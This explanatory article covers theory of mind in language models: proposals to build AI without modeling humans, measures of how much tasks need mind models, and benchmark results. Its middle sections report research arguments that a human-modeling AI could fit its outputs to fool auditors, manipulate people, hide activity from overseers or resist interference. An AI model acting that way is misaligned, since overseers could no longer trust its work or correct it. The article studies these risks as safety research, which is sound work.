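# How much useful AI work depends on modeling human minds

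## Theory of mind, and the case for building AI without it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions to others and to use them to explain, predict or influence behavior. Psychologists have studied it in children and apes since the late 1970s. Computer scientists now study it in language models, the AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and power chatbots and coding assistants. Some of the work people give these systems appears to require theory of mind. A tutor has to find out what a pupil has misunderstood, and a negotiator has to guess what the other side will accept. Other work, such as proving a theorem, appears to require only a clear goal and a way to check the result.

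The difference matters in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Several AI safety researchers have proposed building systems that model people little or not at all. They argue that such systems would be easier to check and worse at manipulation. Whether the proposal is practical depends largely on how much useful work it would rule out.

### The false-belief task

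The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do.

Psychologists usually test for theory of mind with a false-belief task, which asks what someone who believes something untrue will do. In the version given by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), a child watches Jill put a toy in a drawer and leave. While Jill is gone, someone moves the toy to a cupboard. When Jill comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Jill will look for it. Younger children consistently say the cupboard, where the toy really is, while older children say the drawer. Children all over the world make this change, typically in the preschool years.

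Jill's belief has to be false for the test to work. If the toy had stayed in the drawer, a child could answer correctly by reporting its location, without considering Jill's mind. Bloom and German (2000) caution that the task still demands more than theory of mind. The child has to follow two characters through a narrative, work out what one of them could not have seen, and remember both where the object was and where it is now. A child can fail at any of these. The same caution applies to language models, which do well on some standard tests and badly on altered versions of them.

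Theory of mind also develops in stages. According to OECS, preschoolers in North America and Europe come to understand, in order, that people can want different things, believe different things, be ignorant of something, be wrong, and hide what they feel. In China, Japan and Singapore, children understand ignorance before differing beliefs. Anyone who proposes building AI without theory of mind therefore has to specify which of these abilities to leave out.

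### Three senses of modeling a mind

"Modeling minds" can mean at least three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

The least demanding approach is to predict behavior from regularities in past behavior. *Chimpanzee minds* (Povinelli and Vonk, 2003) describes how this might work in an ape. The chimpanzee repeatedly sees pursed lips and bristling hair, groups them into one category (a threat display), learns what tends to follow (a charge or a blow) and adjusts its own behavior. None of these steps involves representing what the other animal feels or intends.

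Rules about behavior can predict a surprising amount without any representation of what others believe. In experiments by Hare, Call and Tomasello that Povinelli and Vonk discuss, a low-ranking chimpanzee was more willing to approach hidden food if a dominant rival had not watched the experimenter hide it. The chimpanzee may have been reasoning about what the rival knew, but it would act the same way if it followed a rule that rivals who were present and facing the food tend to go after it, and rivals who were absent tend not to. Povinelli and Vonk make the same point about deception. A chimpanzee that tricks another must in any case know how its own actions affect the other's actions, and that knowledge alone could explain the trick. If they are right, an AI system with no representation of belief might still learn which outputs get people to do which things.

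Tracking a few mental variables, such as who has seen what, is more demanding. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) asked what someone could represent that would let her keep track, within limits, of what others perceive, know and believe, without representing those states as such. An earlier version of the paper (2011) used this minimal theory of mind to explain how infants, chimpanzees, scrub-jays and adults under mental load can succeed on tasks that seem to require more. Low, Apperly and colleagues, in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, suggest that people have both an efficient system, present from infancy, that tracks belief-like states and a flexible system that develops late and handles beliefs in full. Office software that recorded which colleagues had opened the latest draft, and reminded the others, would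 do something comparable to the efficient system.

The most demanding kind of modeling represents a person in rich detail, including moods, biases and habits of thought. *HumanLLM* (2026) works toward this by training language models to imitate human psychological patterns, including irrational biases, unhealthy ways of coping and traits such as antagonism. In its ethical statement, *HumanLLM* acknowledges that a model expressing such traits faithfully may also produce manipulative or harmful text, and advises against using the resulting models in automated negotiation or political messaging.

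Here, a *mind model* is whatever a system uses to represent a particular person's mental states, whether explicitly or in its internal workings. AI safety researchers often use the broader term *human model* for any learned model of human preferences, approval, thinking or behavior. A program that only predicts whether people will click "yes" on a proposal is a human model, even though it attributes no beliefs to anyone.

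### Two designs that avoid modeling people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the AI safety field, proposed limiting how detailed an AI's models of minds can be. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, uses "genie" to mean an AI that pursues limited goals set by a user. A *behaviorist* genie may not model minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. Yudkowsky compares it to a psychologist of B. F. Skinner's school, from the days when scientists lost prestige by discussing the inner workings of the mind. The system could still be extremely good with material objects and technology, and Yudkowsky thought this might be enough for world-changing achievements.

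Enforcing the restriction is the hard part. The designers would need a class of human models that is safe to use and a reliable way to detect whenever the system tries to model a human. Yudkowsky includes modeling anything partly affected by humans, which covers much of what is on Earth. As an alternative, he describes a system that does not improve itself and whose designers have shaped and limited each capability by hand. People would then have to approve each new subject the system models, and they could not keep up if it proposed one every second.

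Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised two objections in a comment on Arbital. He found it hard to believe that developers would accept such a large loss of efficiency for safety. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He argued that if developers can control a system only until it starts thinking about people, it has a deep flaw, which he expected to cause trouble one way or another. Yudkowsky concedes part of this in his entry, since developers of a behaviorist genie would still have to solve most of the general problems of building an AI that follows instructions and accepts correction.

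In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead assesses a design that restricts subject matter, called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure that it considers nothing outside those subjects. A model without complex knowledge of human behavior would be much less able to trick the people in charge of it.

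Hubinger did not think that the sandbox alone would make such a system safe. The best possible solver of STEM problems would probably still have reasons to acquire resources and resist interference, which would bring it into conflict with humans. A model that considers only its sandbox could also build other models that consider the world outside it. Hubinger thought that confinement to STEM would sharply limit what the system could do, but that solving problems such as protein folding could bring larger economic and medical benefits than any other form of advanced AI. In 2020 it was unclear how well machine learning would scale on such problems compared with language.

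Many safety researchers hope to use early advanced AI systems to help align later ones, that is, to make the later ones pursue what people intend. One drawback on Hubinger's list is that STEM AI could not do this work, because its safety comes from never modeling humans and alignment is partly a question about humans. STEM AI might therefore speed up technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, without matching progress on making AI safe.

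### Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons

Hubinger refers readers to *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, for the reasons to avoid human modeling. Kumar and Garrabrant ask for more practical research on safety methods that work without human models, alongside the methods that use them, but they do not offer a design. Most of the well-known approaches of the time, such as learning a reward from human feedback or having two AI systems debate before a human judge, involved human modeling.

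Their main argument concerns audits. Suppose developers ask an AI system to design mass transit for a new city. They first run it on invented data for a fake city, then on stranger data, and the designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the developers should trust the system with the real city depends on whether it models humans. If it does not, a design that looks good to the auditors probably looks good because it is good. A system that models humans may have fitted its design to what auditors approve of, and they may approve of a bad design.

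Let *g* be the probability that the system produces a design that is good and looks good, and *b* the probability that it produces one that is bad and looks good. The chance that a good-looking design is good is then *g* / (*g* + *b*). With invented values of 0.3 for *g* and 0.1 for *b*, that chance is 75 percent. If knowledge of the auditors helps the system find persuasive bad designs, so that *b* rises to 0.3 while *g* stays the same, the auditors will like more of the designs they see, but the chance that one they like is good falls to 50 percent. Kumar and Garrabrant make the same point using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Human modeling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgment meant to test them, which makes the audit less independent.

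They compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the material. The student's score still indicates some knowledge of the material, but less reliably as it rises.

A system built without human models can still fool its developers, because when they repeatedly reject bad-looking designs and debug the system, they also select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it operates only between versions of the system, whereas a system with a human model can optimize for approval every time it runs. The case for leaving out human models is also weaker where something other than human judgment checks the result. For example, a program that verifies a formal proof line by line has no preferences that the system could learn to satisfy.

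Another group of reasons concerns ordinary bugs, since programmers could implement even a complete theory of safe AI wrongly. Kumar and Garrabrant expect the damage to depend on what the system knows. In their toy example, an error flips the sign of the objective. A system meant to maximize solved puzzles would then leave a lot of them unsolved, while a system with an accurate model of what people want could deliberately pursue what they most want to avoid. Security failures are a related danger. If a powerful system's objective includes human values, an outsider can try to control it by threatening the things people value. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that human models make the worst cases worse, not that they make bugs more frequent.

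They treat manipulation as part of the same problem. Hacking into secure systems, hiding activity from overseers and steering people's decisions are all easier with a good psychological model, which shows the mistakes people make and the loopholes they overlook. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write, so a small deviation from the intended design could turn modelling into manipulation. They don't measure that closeness. Garrabrant later restated the point differently.

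Later researchers have worried about manipulation without drawing the same conclusion. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, lists better-targeted deception and invasion of privacy among the risks, and cites experiments in which language models inferred writers' age, gender and education from their text, even after it was anonymized. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) focuses on threats that arise when a model infers the abilities, preferences or habits of the user or company it is dealing with. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tests reasoning models on theory-of-mind tasks, also mentions manipulation and privacy in its impact statement. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to explore doing without human models, but Nguyen hopes to keep the useful part of theory of mind and reduce the danger,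 for instance by making a trained model unlearn selected abilities.

The remaining reasons are more speculative. "Mind crime" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating morally relevant beings that exist inside a computation. If a system models people in enough detail, its models might share whatever makes people's suffering matter. Kumar and Garrabrant add that humans pursue goals, so a system that predicts humans well might end up containing goal-directed parts that its designers did not plan. They think human modeling raises this risk only slightly.

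These arguments apply to different kinds of modeling. A system that only predicts approval can weaken an audit, even if it doesn't represent anyone's beliefs, while mind crime requires something close to a simulated person. A limit on how detailed models of people can be, like Yudkowsky's, could therefore prevent mind crime without stopping the transit planners' system from learning what they like.

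### The difficulties they concede

Kumar and Garrabrant present their case as a reason for caution and spend much of the essay on the obstacles to it. The most obvious obstacle is usefulness. A system that models people can draw on human preferences to find out what would be useful. Without such a model, someone else has to turn the useful task into a well-defined one that makes no reference to humans. Even if researchers had a superb theorem prover, or a machine that could manufacture objects atom by atom, it is not obvious how they would use it to bring about a better future.

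Tasks that seem unrelated to people also contain information about them. Even stating the problem of designing a transit system requires describing where people live and how they travel. Puzzles reveal something about whoever wrote them. Keeping information about humans out of a system is therefore a matter of degree, and the essay sets no threshold.

A third difficulty is turning vague wishes into specifications, which state a task's requirements completely enough to check the result against them. People who write down an objective nearly always leave out something they care about. Researchers have therefore moved toward systems that infer what the user meant, and Kumar and Garrabrant could not see how to automate that inference without modeling the user.

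The fourth is competitiveness, since modeling humans may be the best way to perform well at many tasks, for reasons unrelated to understanding the instructions. Developers may want a machine to reproduce parts of human thinking, and those parts may carry information about human preferences that nobody can separate out.

Kumar and Garrabrant concluded that developers should decide early whether to model humans very well or not at all. They also suggested steering the field toward systems that would not acquire human models by default, such as an AI trained in a virtual world instead of on human text and video. Language models, by contrast, learn mainly from text written by people.

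### Shah's objection and Garrabrant's answer

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, disagreed with the essay, and he and Garrabrant debated it in a recorded conversation in February 2021. In the transcript, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), both change their positions somewhat.

Shah first claimed that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on its training method. A physics system trained with heavy human feedback would still learn mostly physics. Garrabrant replied that the kind of feedback matters. Feedback on results alone need not carry much information about people, but if people also judge how the system reached its results, it will learn what kinds of reasoning they approve of. Shah accepted this. He guessed, with figures he admitted were made up, that feedback on the process might multiply the information about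 people in a physics system by ten, but add only one percent in sales or marketing, where the task already contains so much of it.

This concession strengthened Shah's objection. People oversee a system's thinking by giving feedback on its process, so developers who want to keep human information out have to give up much of that oversight. They would reward correct answers and let the system find its own way of reasoning, through a search that both men compared to evolution. The resulting reasoning could be alien, and nobody would have corrected it as it developed. In a summary posted with the transcript on Bensinger's page, Shah called this loss of oversight the main counterargument, since human oversight could plausibly make AI much safer.

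Garrabrant did not dispute this drawback, but he answered that both approaches carry risks. Avoiding human models could leave a system's reasoning unsupervised, while using them could produce a system that manipulates people in ways nobody can detect. He would not say with confidence which risk was worse. Since nobody else could rank them either, he wanted researchers to work on both approaches, and avoiding human models had received far less attention.

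Garrabrant also gave a new reason for his side, which he now considered stronger than anything in the 2019 essay. He was concerned about whether an overseer could tell modeling people from manipulating them, and no longer relied on the idea that a system might slide from one into the other. With perhaps twenty years of work, he thought, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, and could then forbid thinking about humans. But if the system has legitimate reasons to think about humans, the overseer has to separate honest uses of that knowledge from manipulative ones, and he saw no hope of doing so.

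Both men were therefore defending a form of oversight. Shah wanted people to shape a system's reasoning as it learns, and Garrabrant wanted them to be able to inspect that reasoning for a forbidden subject. Much of their disagreement was about how good the tools for looking inside AI systems will become, and Shah was more optimistic.

Shah also worried about how the approach would scale. He thought STEM AI might well be the safer choice for a system somewhat smarter than humans, because a system that knows little about people cannot easily deceive them. But a far more capable system with its own goals could seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, and learn about humans very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever. He pictured using it to develop a particular technology, such as brain scanning, that would make a safer next step possible.

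By the end, Shah was slightly more interested in the idea but still would not have put resources into it. He thought the path with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He did favor pushing AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, though he saw that as mostly separate from technical research.

Garrabrant and Shah spent little time on usefulness, although Shah noted in his summary that systems without human models would probably struggle with many useful tasks. When Steve Byrnes, an audience member, asked for a plausible story in which such a system is competitive, Garrabrant could not give one that fitted physics as we know it, and Shah said he would bet against there being one. A reader of the transcript objected that companies would use whatever gives the best results at the lowest price. Shah answered that he and Garrabrant knew about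 those incentives and had left them out because the two probably agreed on how strong the incentives were.

They were discussing hypothetical systems powerful enough to change the course of history. For the AI that people use now, researchers can measure how much of its coding, mathematics, teaching, bargaining and persuading would still be useful if it could not model the people involved.

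## How to tell whether a task needs a model of someone's mind

A task can involve several people, and a system may need to understand only some of them. Suppose a museum director asks an AI system to arrange the loan of a painting and write the label that will hang beside it. The system needs to understand the director because the request leaves things out, such as how much the museum will pay, and the lender because the system has to reach a deal with them. The label will fail if it assumes knowledge that visitors don't have, and a curator with her own tastes has to approve it.

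A task may require a model of the person who asks for the work, the people the system acts on or works with, the people the result is for, or the person who judges it. One person often fills several of these roles, as when a pupil asks a tutor for help. Some tasks don't require a model of anyone. For example, a system can prove a theorem that a mathematician has stated in a formal language without knowing anything about people, as long as a program checks the proof. But if the mathematician wants a proof that students can follow, the system also has to consider what they would understand.

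An experiment that scores results by human approval credits a model of someone's mind for helping the AI please the judge, as well as for helping it do the job better. Kumar and Garrabrant's audits have the same problem.

### The value of knowing a mental state

Decision theory has a standard measure of what a piece of information is worth. It is the result a decision-maker can expect if she gets the information before acting, minus the result she can expect if she acts without it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the measure to an AI agent that is unsure what its user wants. Let θ be the user's intent, *b*(θ) the probability that the agent assigns to each possible intent, and *U*(θ, *a*) how good action *a* is if the intent is θ. If the agent acts at once, the best it can expect is

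*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*), summing over the possible intents.

Suppose the agent first receives a cue *y*, such as an answer to a question, which changes its probabilities to *b<sub>y</sub>*. The value of the information is then

VoI = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b<sub>y</sub>*) − *V*(*b*), summing over the possible cues.

The same formula works if θ is what a buyer would pay or what a pupil has misunderstood. The value of a mind model is then the expected gain from knowing that mental state before acting.

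For example, suppose a manager asks for "the latest sales figures", which could mean the week's figures (probability 0.6) or the quarter's (0.4). A system that always sends the week's figures succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the manager's earlier messages contain a cue that points to the intended reading 90 percent of the time, whichever reading that is, a system that follows the cue succeeds 90 percent of the time, an improvement of 30 percentage points.

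If the probabilities are 0.95 for the week and 0.05 for the quarter, the same cue does not help. Out of 1,000 such requests, 50 are for the quarter's figures, and the cue correctly points to the quarter in 45 of them. But it also points to the quarter in 95 of the 950 requests for the week's figures, so the week is the better guess even when the cue points to the quarter. A system that always follows the cue is right 90 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for one that ignores it and always chooses the week. If the manager names the period, the specification is complete and no cue about her intent can improve it.

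These calculations assume that all mistakes are equally bad. If the rare mistake is much worse than the others, a model of the user's mind can help even when one meaning is far more likely. Suppose a user says "clear out the old files", which means "delete them" with probability 0.95 and "archive them" with probability 0.05. Count a correct action as 1, needless archiving as 0 and an unwanted deletion as −20. Without a cue, the system should archive, for an expected value of 0.05. With the 90 percent cue, it can delete when the cue indicates deletion and archive otherwise, which raises the expected value to 0.80.

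Asking a question also takes the user's time, so Dong and colleagues let the agent ask only if the value of the information exceeds a penalty for that time. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) add in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that the user may correct a mistake without being asked. If correcting mistakes takes little effort, the agent may do just as well by acting first. They also distinguish a question's value from how much it reduces uncertainty, since the answer can reveal a lot about a user without helping with the task. In simulated household tasks, their agent satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a system trained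 to ask for clarification, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

The formula has two limits as a test of whether a task needs a mind model. First, a complete specification removes doubt only about the person who asks. An agent told to "sell this car for the highest price you can get by Friday" may have no doubt about the seller's wishes, but it still gains from knowing what the buyer would pay. Second, the formula assigns the same value to knowing a mental state whether the system infers it or is told. A drop-down menu that makes the manager choose "week" or "quarter" supplies her intent without any modeling. The value of knowing a mental state perfectly is therefore the most a mind model can contribute to the decision.

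### Substitutes for a system without theory of mind

An ideal experiment would compare two systems that differ only in whether they can model minds. Nobody has such a pair, so researchers use substitutes.

One way to tell is to hide or reveal the mental states. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use a persuasion game, MindGames, in which the persuader either sees what the other player knows and values or has to find out. The hidden version requires theory of mind, but it also requires the persuader to ask the right questions, remember the answers and plan several moves ahead. The revealed version still requires some theory of mind, because the persuader has to work out which facts will change the other player's choice. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), an earlier study of the game, suggests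 that the load on working memory also makes the comparison less clear when the players are human.

Another approach is to remove a component that models the user. In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a coding agent with and without a second language model that tracks the user's preferences. Removing the second model also removes the extra computation it provides, so a fairer control would keep it and give it a different job. The remaining agent is also a language model and may still infer what the user wants, so the experiment measures the benefit of adding a dedicated user model to whatever ability the agent already had.

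Developers can also train an agent without human partners, usually by having it play with copies of itself, and then pair it with people. It may do badly only because it hasn't learned human habits and conventions. It could still be good at tracking what a partner knows, since its copies also had different information and goals at different moments.

An easier method is to compare the system with a rule that ignores the person. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) checked whether AI teachers' choices fit a model that infers what the learner doesn't know or simpler rules, such as pointing the learner to the largest rewards. The model and the rules often lead to the same lesson, so only problems where they lead to different lessons can show which one fits better. The result also depends on the choice of rule. A poor rule makes mind-modeling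 look indispensable even though a better one may do nearly as well, like the rule about absent rivals that could explain the chimpanzees' behavior. A good fit with the mind-modeling account also shows only that the teacher chooses as if it were modeling the learner.

The most direct method is ablation, in which researchers disable the parts of a network that seem to support reasoning about minds. But one part can serve several purposes. A false-belief task also requires entity tracking, which means keeping track of where things are in the story, and damage to that ability would look like damage to theory of mind. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the disabled ones and hide the loss. Disabling an equal number of randomly chosen parts and testing the damaged network on unrelated tasks helps with the problem of shared parts, but not with compensation.

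### Missing information and missing inference

A system can misjudge what someone wants because it lacks evidence or because it draws the wrong conclusion from the evidence it has. Dong and colleagues give the example of a request to book a flight to London that doesn't specify budget, departure time or layovers. They argue that even a very capable system can't fill such gaps without outside input. If an agent books the wrong flight, we learn little about its theory of mind, except perhaps that it should have known to ask.

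More reasoning does not reliably help agents decide when to ask for clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased and adapted poorly to whether a question was worth asking.

The standard formula covers only missing information, because it assumes that the decision-maker instantly draws every conclusion the evidence supports. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) illustrates the gap with a locked safe. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination is useful, but it doesn't change someone's beliefs about the secret inside, so the digits have no value under the formula. The paper proposes a broader measure that also counts the benefit of learning a better way to compute. Similarly, a user's old messages are sometimes valuable only to a system that can work out what they imply.

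An experiment can distinguish a lack of information from a failure of inference by comparing three versions of a task. In one the system gets only the request, in another it also gets the user's past messages, and in the third someone tells it what the user wants. The system lacked information if the messages are enough to restore its performance, and it failed at inference if it recovers only when told what the user wants. *ToM-SWE* comes close to this design, since it includes an agent that can search the raw records of past sessions but has no separate model to interpret them.

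### Having an ability and using it

A system may also know what someone believes but fail to act on that knowledge. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested this with short stories, asking what a character knows, what the character will do, and whether that behavior is reasonable. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, answered 99.4 percent of the questions about mental states correctly but only 28.9 percent of those about behavior. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50 percent, so the model tended to choose the wrong one. With a reminder of the character's mental state in the prompt, its score on behavior rose to 63.2 percent.

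The reminder more than doubled the score, which suggests that much of the failure came from the model not using what it could already recognize. But 63.2 percent is not far above chance, and help with one skill could hurt another. When Saxena and colleagues gave the model worked examples instead, its score on behavior rose to 66.0 percent, but its score on judging behavior fell from 26.2 to 14.0 percent. The model's overall score without help, 51.5 percent, does not show why it failed or how help with one skill affects another.

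Predicting a character's behavior is still answering a question about a story. Acting well on what another person believes or wants, which is applied theory of mind in the stricter sense, may be a different ability. *Position* (2024) reports that language models playing simple games with very simple partners could be good at predicting a partner but poor at responding to it, or the reverse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

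An experiment may find that removing a system's knowledge of people doesn't lower its performance on a task. This could happen because the system never used that knowledge, and a system that did use it might have performed much better. The result therefore shows that this system didn't need a model of minds to perform as it did, but it doesn't show how much one could help with the task.

### Simulated people and real ones

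Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The same AI agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. The simulators tended to give all the relevant details at the start and rarely complained. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3 percent of people's messages.

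*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the simulator moved an agent's success rate on shopping tasks from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. In a smaller set of tasks, the agent succeeded less often with simulators than with American participants on the hardest tasks, and more often on moderately difficult ones. Chance may explain part of that pattern, because the researchers sorted tasks by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulator, and extreme results tend to become less extreme when a test is repeated.

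It is hard to say whether simulation makes modeling a user's mind look more or less useful than it is. A simulated customer who volunteers everything leaves little to infer, which makes modeling look less useful. But a simulated customer who follows a fixed written profile may be easier to figure out than a real person, which would make modeling look more useful.

Apart from the problems with simulation, the scores can differ from people's judgments of success. In the customer-service study, an automatic check counted a task as done if the database ended up in the expected state. Participants rated 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33 percent of those that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Because the participants were playing assigned roles, their judgments may also differ from those of customers with their own money at stake.

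### Why the drops are not comparable

Suppose again that the two readings of the request for sales figures have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and that a system uses the manager's earlier messages to choose correctly 90 percent of the time. If we also invent plausible side effects, the five kinds of experiment would produce five different results for the same ability.

| Experiment | Better condition | Worse condition | Drop |
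|---|---|---|---|
| State the manager's intent, then hide it | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| Remove the component that reads her messages | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Compare with a rule that picks a reading at random | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Disable part of the network, which also spoils a quarter of the reports that would have been right | 90% | 45% | 45 points |
| Train a new system without people, which always picks the less likely reading | 90% | 40% | 50 points |

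A system that is good at inferring intent loses little performance when researchers hide the intent, but loses a lot when they remove the component that infers it. So a small drop is a sign of skill in the first test, but a large drop is in the second.

The result also depends on the mix of tasks. If the manager names the period in half of her requests, removing the component lowers the score by 15 points instead of 30. An average can also hide the cases where a mind model matters most. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) argues that theory of mind is most useful in rare situations, where past behavior is a poor guide, but considers it an open question how a system that learns from observation could acquire it. A benchmark of routine requests would show little of this benefit.

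A 40-point drop in coding and a 10-point drop in persuasion do not show that coding depends more on mind models unless the two experiments removed the same thing, left the system with similar alternatives, and scored the results similarly.

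## How well language models reason about minds today

The strongest language models now match or beat people on many written tests of theory of mind. They are less reliable when a story departs from the familiar pattern of these tests, and when they have to act on what someone believes instead of reporting it. Researchers disagree about how the models pass the tests, and so about what a high score shows.

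### From GPT-3 to the first successes

In 2022, large language models could follow the facts of a story but often got its characters' beliefs wrong. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 on ToMi, a set of short stories based on the false-belief task. In one story, Noah and Nathan are in a garden with a banana in a basket. Nathan leaves, Noah moves the banana to a suitcase, and the question is where Nathan will look for it. GPT-3 correctly answered 90 to 100 percent of the questions about where objects were or had been, but at most 60 percent of those about what characters believed. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50 percent.

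GPT-3 also did badly on SocialIQa, a multiple-choice test about motives and reactions in everyday situations. It scored 55 percent, more than 30 points below people, and often confused one person in a story with another. In one story, Aubrey earned extra money by babysitting Tracy's children, and GPT-3 predicted that Tracy would want to save up for a vacation. The largest version of GPT-3 did only slightly better than smaller ones, so Sap and colleagues doubted that size alone would solve the problem.

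Within months, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that newer models solved many standard false-belief tasks. Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 that this success was fragile, because small changes to the stories, such as making a container transparent, made the model fail. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with human participants. According to *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), they found that leading models could match or exceed people on some tests, mainly those in text or with a rigid structure.

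### Altered stories

Ullman's objection applied to models that answered immediately. Later reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested whether such models are more robust, using Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. All four made no mistakes on the classic false-belief stories, and only Grok-3-mini made mistakes on stories about what one character thinks another believes.

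Ullman's altered stories were online, and the models might have seen them in training, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase and leaves. Adu comes back into the room, not knowing what happened in his absence. The models have to say where he will look for the flower. The intended answer is the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view on top of it. No model earned a point, and Claude's summary of its reasoning labeled the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

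The models did almost as badly on a version in which Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium. Yet they did well on a story about a see-through shoebox, where the text states that you can see what is inside. In the flower stories the reader has to work out that the object is visible, and de Haan and colleagues suspect that this requires picturing the scene. The intended answer is also debatable, because the story stresses that Adu doesn't know what happened, and a reader could take the question to be about where he expects the flower to be. They did not test people, so it is unclear how many would have answered "the suitcase".

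On the other five alterations, Claude scored 100 percent with reasoning on and 70 percent with it off. In one story, Jake fills a shoebox with toys, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models better at finding answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new ability.

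The mistake about the flower fits a pattern in other results that de Haan and colleagues cite. On a reworded version of ToMi, OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest effort, got 99.5 percent of the false-belief questions right but only 28.5 percent of the true-belief ones, in which the character has not missed anything. An earlier model, o1-preview, scored 100 and 36 percent. A model that treats every character as mistaken would get a perfect score on a test with only false-belief questions, and that score would overstate its ability.

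### Comparisons with people

The CoMMET benchmark compares language models with people. Chen and colleagues adapted it from a test that psychologists use with children, and it covers desires, emotions, sarcasm and moral blame as well as beliefs. Each story has several parts, with questions after each part that people and models answer in their own words. A story counts as correct only if every answer is right. On text-only stories, Claude Opus 4.7 got 93.2 percent right, GPT-5.4 got 87.5 percent and people got 76.1 percent.

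One of the harder stories is about a boy named Leo, who tells his mother that he wants a red race car. While she waits in line, he changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot, but the store is too noisy for her to hear. The cars are sold out, so she buys a robot and apologizes that the store was out of the toy he asked for. Leo is surprised to find a robot in the bag. To explain his surprise, the reader has to see that Leo thought his mother had heard him, and so took her apology to mean that the robots were sold out. Claude Opus 4.7 got 57.1 percent of such stories completely right and GPT-5.4 got 47.6 percent, while people got 25 percent.

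Models can score higher than people on this test, but they may do so simply because they read more carefully. People answered only some of the stories, and Chen and colleagues report that adults overthought them or missed details. When a story depended on a picture, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell to 62.5 percent and people's fell to 52 percent. In one such story, a girl asks her father for "the big cookie", but he can't see the biggest one from where he stands. Most models, including GPT-5.4, predicted that he would pack the biggest cookie. When told that he had packed the medium one, they suggested that the big one might be too large for a snack.

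### Beliefs about beliefs

In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) test some of the newest models evaluated so far on questions about what people believe about one another's beliefs. A first-order question is "Where does Amy think the cake is?" A fourth-order question is "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" They point out that the longer question is not necessarily harder, because if all four people watched the cake's last move together, that one event determines the answer at every level.

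In Hi-ToM, a benchmark from 2023, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions, which ask about beliefs nested four levels deep, depended on a different event at each level. In 85 percent of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a question with fewer levels or the object's real location. High scores on such questions are weak evidence that a model can reason through four levels.

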